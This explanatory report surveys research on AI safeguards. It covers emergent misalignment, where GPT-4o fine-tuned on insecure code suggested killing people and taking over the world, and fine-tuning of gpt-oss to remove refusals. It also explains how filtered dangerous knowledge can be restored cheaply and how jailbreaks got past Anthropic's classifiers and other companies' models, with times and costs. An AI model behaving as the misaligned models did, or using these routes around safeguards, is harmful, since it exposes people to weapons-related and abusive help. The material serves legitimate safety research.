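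Qi and colleagues want developers to state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. A safe rated TL-15 should resist an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model might specify the attacker's data, computing power and number of attempts. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a defence can do is make the work sufficiently burdensome.

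### When a narrow flaw makes a model broadly harmful

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some about killing people and taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

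The rate of misaligned answers depended on which questions the researchers counted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Insecure code is a defect in the training data, but it isn't data bias in the sense used here, because a security flaw can hurt anyone who runs the program, whatever group they belong to. A developer could balance the data perfectly across groups, leave the insecure code in, and still get a model that talks about killing people.

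In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with other kinds of bad data. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model misaligned, and correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

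The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones, and people checking training data are more likely to miss them.

Losing refusals does not explain the whole effect. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, from a few narrow areas such as bad responses to vulnerable users. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did.

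The researchers traced much of the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the altered models behave better. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to imitate toxic characters during pretraining, and the bad examples made it more likely to act like one.

The misalignment caused by the insecure code was easy to repair once someone knew about it. Training on a further 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely. Such misalignment may also be less common outside the laboratory, where training data is rarely wrong throughout. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

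Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, then had each version complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

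Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 being the best. The researchers subtracted the insecure version's average score from the secure version's, because even secure code can weaken a model's safety training a little. They trained each open-weight model twice, with different random seeds.

| Model | Weights | Gap in first run | Gap in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
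| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-4o also became misaligned, with a gap of 2.38, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did in both runs. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, but that trend depends on a handful of very large ones, and the size of GPT-4o is a third-party estimate. The scores are also approximate, since a second AI grader agreed only moderately with the first.

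Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs in which an open-weight model became misaligned, stopping early would have produced a model that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. OpenAI's service does not let customers stop partway, so for GPT-4o the researchers made the training steps smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

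Their explanation works less well for medical advice. When they trained 12 models on reckless advice to patients, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the progress on the task. Part of the reason may be that the sentences also test attitudes to safety and harm, so a model that had learned to give reckless advice was bound to score badly.

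In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules on one narrow task. None produced clearly better behaviour while fitting the training data equally well. If that is true more generally, gentler training may help mainly because the model learns less from the bad examples.

Emergent misalignment changes how a model tends to behave. A model that recommends robbing a bank, for example, has become hostile without learning anything about how to rob one.

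### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether further training could add harmful skills. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's best training methods to act as an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They published their findings but not the weights of the altered models.

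The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities stayed intact. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by giving it specialist material and training it to search the web, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

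The altered model did much better than the released version on many of the biology tests. On a set of questions about planning a biological attack, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to web search and to the model no longer refusing.

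The model remained below human experts on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search.

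Training added even less in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat the altered model on every test. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

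Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of the software might be able to make that many. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio provided some outside evidence.

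The experiment may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. The researchers had limited training data, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not teach it the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. Most tests also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and nobody measured whether a person with the altered model could do more than a person without it.

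By contrast, Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do, because they did not give those models the same extra training. They concluded that its release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that judging each release against the previous one can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, the best open-weight model now scores 40, and each new release adds four points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but the fifth release reaches 60.

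The reassuring result also applies only to gpt-oss-120b, which is more than a year old. A stronger model might already have the general skills that gpt-oss lacked in cybersecurity, such as managing time and using tools, and further training might then improve it much more. TamperBench does not settle this, because it measured harmful answers from much smaller models and did not try to make them more skilled.

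Anyone who releases a stronger open-weight model would therefore need to repeat the experiment on it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Developers may run such tests privately, but outsiders then have to find out for themselves what an altered model can do after the weights are public.

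## Experiments: removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Further training can bring out dangerous knowledge only if the model already has it or the new data supplies it. Some developers therefore remove hazardous material from the training data before pretraining, which goes well beyond correcting bias. If changing the training data could make a model safe by itself, removing this material would be the most likely way to do it.

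### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to make models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal. Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so careful checking of each one would be expensive. The researchers built a filter with a cheap first stage and a more careful second one:

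1. A program checks each document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms stays in the training data.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain hazardous knowledge. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

More than 90% of the documents passed the word list, so the classifier only had to process the rest. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

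The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that the word list flags, such as a history of vaccination that mentions several pathogens. In the stronger version of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, they did the same for most of the training and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

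The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them for dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but the test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

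On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, so they may have kept some knowledge or some skill at guessing. Filtering hardly changed their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

### What the filtered models withstood

Filtering performed best in tests of resistance to tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant. They estimated that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining had withstood.

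Fine-tuning a filtered model on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the dangerous knowledge, although the same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A business that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own harmless documents is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

The 10,000 steps are not a guaranteed minimum. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might have worked better, and Rosati and colleagues later recovered more by rewriting the weights of one of these models before training it.

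The filter also failed when someone supplied the missing information. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions from the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no defence tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

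How much this matters depends on the person's expertise. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document with a search tool could simply read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the document. The same weakness could be useful to the provider of a closed model, who could connect the model to a library of restricted documents for approved users and give everyone else only the filtered model.

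The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous documents to include errors, then added the rewritten documents to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

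### Deleting words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, but a filter that works on whole documents has to keep all of it or none. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to flag individual tokens instead. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank replaces each flagged token. They filtered out medicine, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject.

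They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and blanking out tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. One model's answer to a question about bone cysts was that they "are a type of bacteria".

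The slowdown increased with the size of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. It suggests that a small model mainly learns general patterns of language, which the filtered data still contains, while a larger model also learns the subject itself, which the filter removes. The trend is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it continues in models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest of these models.

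### When the labels are wrong

Filters depend on accurate labels. Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time, and filtering quickly became less effective when they added random errors. A stricter setting that removes anything remotely medical makes up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, but it also lowers performance on everything else.

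Token classifiers can be trained without a label for every token. Rathi and Radford trained some on labels for whole documents or sentences, and these filtered only slightly worse than classifiers trained on token-by-token labels. Token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels could also improve on those labels, while document classifiers could not.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that makes labelling errors less harmful. Instead of withholding the dangerous text, they confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights that the developer can delete. During pretraining:

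- text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights;
- text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off;
- text without a clear label can change any of the weights.

When pretraining ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Dangerous text that nobody labelled does less damage than it would with a filter, because the reserved weights already specialise in the subject and the text mostly changes those weights.

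In one test, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights. Spanish is also far easier to tell from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

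A more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. The aim was to remove the model's knowledge of biology, and Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels identified the biology articles. Deleting the reserved weights removed more of this knowledge than a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

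Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model with 800 million weights separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When they labelled only half of the training data, ordinary filtering barely worked. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the filtered model was as good as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training. With removable modules the figure was 60%, which is better but still leaves a lot of knowledge in place.

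A provider could use such modules to offer different versions of a model without paying to train each one separately. In the experiment, five versions took a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models. Approved virologists could use a version with the virology module, while the public version would lack it. A thief who copied only the public version would not get the missing module, whereas someone who stole the weights of Claude Fable would also get the abilities of Mythos. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

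### How long the knowledge stays out

Missing knowledge can come back if someone fine-tunes the model on the missing subject. Three groups, including Rathi & Radford and Shilov et al., measured how much text this took. Each compared its method with RMU, an unlearning technique that scrambles a finished model's representations.

The third method, from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), adds a step to ordinary filtering. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the pretraining data. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents.

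The table shows how much text it took for each model to predict text on the missing subject as well as an unfiltered model does. Each amount is a multiple of the amount it took after RMU.

| Method | Model and missing subject | Text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.8 billion weights, medicine | 1.5 times |
| Blanking out tokens | 1.8 billion weights, medicine | 13 times |
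| Filtering documents | 254 million weights, biology | About 7 times |
| Deleting reserved weights | 254 million weights, biology | About 7 times |
| Filtering documents | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.7 times |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | 1 billion weights, medicine | 14 times |

The advantage of filtering documents varies widely. Filtering did worse than RMU in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, partly because they applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for filtering, which none of the three experiments matches. They used a larger model, compared filtering with circuit breaking, and tested how the model answered questions instead of how well it predicted text.

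A large multiple can also be a small amount of training. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised the amount of fine-tuning text needed for recovery about 20 times, from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, but that is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pretraining. The recovery may be partly superficial, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style. At the end of fine-tuning, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

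### Protein models and a repair for under 80 dollars

Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Researchers use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, which helps them design medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. For this reason, the developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open excluded data on many viruses from training.

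In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering by training models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all available proteins and others with viral proteins removed. They then measured the correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. The correlation is 1 when the two rank the mutations in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

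| Kind of protein | Gain from the smallest to the largest model, unfiltered | The same gain, with viral proteins filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size improved the filtered models almost as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about a third as much on viral ones. Filtering therefore had a stronger effect on larger models, as it does with text.

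The loss in performance varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models were best at predicting those. On proteins from influenza's family, the filtered model with 3 billion weights did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A safeguard that works on average may do very little to reduce a model's ability to predict proteins from a particular virus that people fear.

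The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, the model with 650 million weights cost about $15 to restore, and the one with 150 million weights less than $2.

Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost up to about $8,000, but two sizes are a weak basis for projection. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

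The paper gives several other reasons for caution. Each model was trained only once, and the experiments tested a single design, which is comparatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without a filter. Better predictions about viral proteins also do not necessarily make a model more able to cause harm, and no test yet connects the two for models of this kind.

### Whether computing or data is the obstacle

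Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, though they did not try it. O'Brien and colleagues reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips, so one run takes at most 10 chip-hours, which would cost $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

The $50 figure is calculated correctly, but it may not be enough to restore the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores it, while O'Brien and colleagues present them as an amount that their models withstood. If the second reading is right, a full recovery would cost more than $50. Even at $500, almost anyone with the skill to use the computing could afford it.

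O'Brien and colleagues had largely conceded this point a year earlier. They wrote that a person equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They think good data is the scarce input. They note that the WMDP tests and accompanying document collections cost over $200,000 to make, and infer that suitable fine-tuning data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. Hazardous material would be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute.

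This argument fails for protein models because the sequences of most viral proteins are in public databases, so the main expense is computing. The argument is stronger for text, but the $200,000 is a poor guide to the cost because it covers chemistry and computer security as well as biology, and includes writing the test questions. A filter also mostly removes text that was already public, so the expense is in recognising which documents matter. The first person to do this could share the results with everyone.

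The two positions are therefore compatible. Restoring a filtered language model's knowledge probably takes little computing but considerably more work to prepare the data, which would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group. O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it does.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models, and one of their findings supports this. When they filtered only some kinds of virus out of the training data, the model with 650 million weights got worse at those kinds but stayed about as good at the others. Apparently it needed examples from a family to learn about that family, and learned little from related ones. A database that released the most sensitive sequences only to approved researchers might therefore hold back a capability that filtering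 one model's training data cannot.

### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Filtering has worked less well against insults and other toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues describe two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the pretraining data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. Some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models with the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

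Both groups proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model that has rarely seen abuse may be worse at recognising abusive requests, and so worse at learning to refuse them. But if this were right, filtering out dangerous biology should also backfire, and in *Deep Ignorance* it did not.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that the explanation holds for propensities but not for precise knowledge. A model can be rude using words that appear in thousands of harmless documents, so deleting the rude documents doesn't remove its ability to be rude. The details of a laboratory technique appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily make up the details.

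Rathi and Radford found some support for this distinction. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. A model whose training data had medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it refused other questions no more often. The researchers think the model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic requests use familiar words, so they lack this clue.

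The filtering method also matters. When whole documents had been removed from its training data, a model trained to refuse medical questions refused ordinary questions almost as often. The filtered models were also poor at distinguishing parts of the missing subject, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse only the dangerous ones.

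The distinction does not explain every result. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that the effects of filtering last when it removes an entire scientific or engineering field. They report that the effects have not lasted for niche scientific topics, even though facts about a niche topic are precise, possibly because a model can rebuild a narrow topic from the wider field around it. They also cite Wallace and colleagues, who found that the filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

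Filtering a whole field out of the training data works only if the public can do without that field. Computer security is a difficult case because so much of it is dual use, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question.

The hypothesis also applies to correcting bias. Prejudice in a model's answers is a propensity in this sense, because a model can express it in ordinary words. If a developer deletes every prejudiced document from the training data, the model may still make prejudiced remarks and be worse at recognising them. These experiments did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to measure whether cleaner data produces a fairer model instead of assuming it does.

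### How a filter can bring bias back

A filter that removes dangerous text also removes harmless text, and it may remove more of it from some groups than from others. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues name cultural bias in content moderation as a known weakness of filtering, and Casper and colleagues cite four studies on the subject, from 2021 and 2025. A filter based on a word list flags a word whether someone is using it as an insult, quoting it or applying it to themselves. If a minority reclaims a slur, or has to write often about the abuse it receives, a filter for toxic text can discard a larger share of that group's writing than of other people's. A classifier can make the same mistake if the people who labelled its training examples made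 it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer corrects a skew in the training data by collecting 1,000 documents in each of two dialects. A toxicity filter then removes 5% of the documents in one dialect and 25% in the other.

- First dialect: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 documents left
- Second dialect: 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 documents left

The developer started with equal numbers of documents in the two dialects, but the second now has about a fifth fewer than the first. The missing documents are the ones that mention difficult subjects. A model trained on the rest might misread the second dialect more often, which would be data bias, in the sense used here, caused by a guardrail.

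Filters for scientific knowledge could have a similar effect. The documents that Rathi and Radford used to train their classifiers include a report that leishmaniasis, a disease carried by sand flies, was spreading in Syria because the war had disrupted sanitation. A filter that removes whole documents about disease could discard such a report, including its information about the war. Countries with more infectious disease would probably lose more of their coverage. Blanking out only the medical words would preserve the rest of the report.

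The tests in *Deep Ignorance* would not reveal such a problem. They cover school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension, but none compares how well the model works for different groups of people. A model can keep its average score while getting worse for a small group. A developer who filters the data after correcting a skew would therefore have to check the balance again, both in the remaining documents and in the finished model's errors.

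## Tests of guarded systems and trials with people

Most people who use a closed model can only send it requests, so the guardrails that matter for them are the model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it. Developers and governments test these by asking skilled people to get past them, and report the hours, costs and success rates. Trials with novices instead measure the uplift that an AI model gives them.

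### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic trains classifiers to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a written list of rules that it calls a constitution. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that a language model without refusal training first writes requests and answers in every category, permitted and forbidden. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and another automated system adds attacks. The classifiers learn from all of these examples and a set of harmless conversations. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

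One classifier reads the request. Another estimates, after every token the model writes, whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through.

To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues worry most about such jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with many steps and cannot check the answers. The researchers estimate that the roughly 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours on the test, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

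The testers had to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester, across all attempts, got six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model's. But half that detail was enough for payment, so testers had little reason to seek more detailed answers.

This early version was far too strict for ordinary use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more lenient version that targeted chemical weapons and needed less computing, and tested it with kinds of automated jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run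 the model.

People and automated attacks therefore tested different systems, and the one that withstood thousands of hours of human effort could not have been sold as a product. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so the extra refusals affect chemists more than other users.

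Sharma and colleagues argue that even an imperfect classifier can ruin a project with many steps. In a simplified version of their calculation, a person has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each step, the best tester's rate, and needs good answers at all ten:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

They present this as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and that a person who gets a poor answer cannot find a better one in a textbook or from another model.

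### The 2026 classifiers

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the design, partly because the classifier that checked the answers had no access to the requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with one that evaluates requests and answers together. They then reduced the computation the system needed in two stages. In the final version, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards also use a probe followed by a larger classifier.

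Paid testers attacked each version with eight questions. In the table, a flaw counts as high-risk if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions.

| Version | Added computing (first version = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
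| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in added computing. The last version in the table adds less than 1%, assuming the first added about as much as the 2025 system did. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate of wrongly refused requests with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but the first version's rate was only 0.073% in their own measurements, so the gain is smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

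It is less certain that the final version is harder to break. At the first version's rate, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the single flaw they found took 30 hours to find. That flaw did not produce answers to all eight questions, whereas four of the jailbreaks against the first version did.

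Test results also depend on who does the testing. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final version may be partly due to who tested it.

The researchers found evidence that the probe and the larger classifier tend to miss different requests. The two layers' scores agreed less closely than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did, and using both layers stopped more of a stored set of jailbreaks than using either alone.

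A jailbreak can also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. An attacker may therefore get a harmful answer that is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the wide gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

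Anthropic built the guardrail, wrote the questions and used a language model to grade the answers, so its employees could have unintentionally made the results look good at many points. But they published the flaws, including those that outsiders found, and let British and American government testers attack various versions of the guardrail.

### How long government experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies, often before release. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

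The time needed to defeat safeguards has risen a great deal, at least in biology. AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

That evidence covers one pair of systems, in one of the fields that companies defend most heavily. Protection can be uneven across fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

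More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

The Decoder reports that in a later cybersecurity test, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had specified. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. Since nobody confirmed that the changes worked, users may have needed more or less than six hours to jailbreak the final version.

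These times are upper limits on what the best attacker would need, because someone more skilled or luckier might have been faster. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It says its biological tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix. Finding many flaws in a guardrail can therefore mean that its developer is looking for them.

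AISI does not expect safeguards to stop all misuse, but it argues that strong guardrails on today's leading models can delay cheap access to a dangerous capability while governments and companies prepare for it. It expects the delay to be temporary because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, and others will eventually build equally capable models with weaker protection.

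### What a jailbreak costs

Cost is another way to compare guardrails. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, announced results for four leading models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each model, 1,000 random and 500 guided by experts. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

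| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200, according to FAR.AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200, according to FAR.AI |

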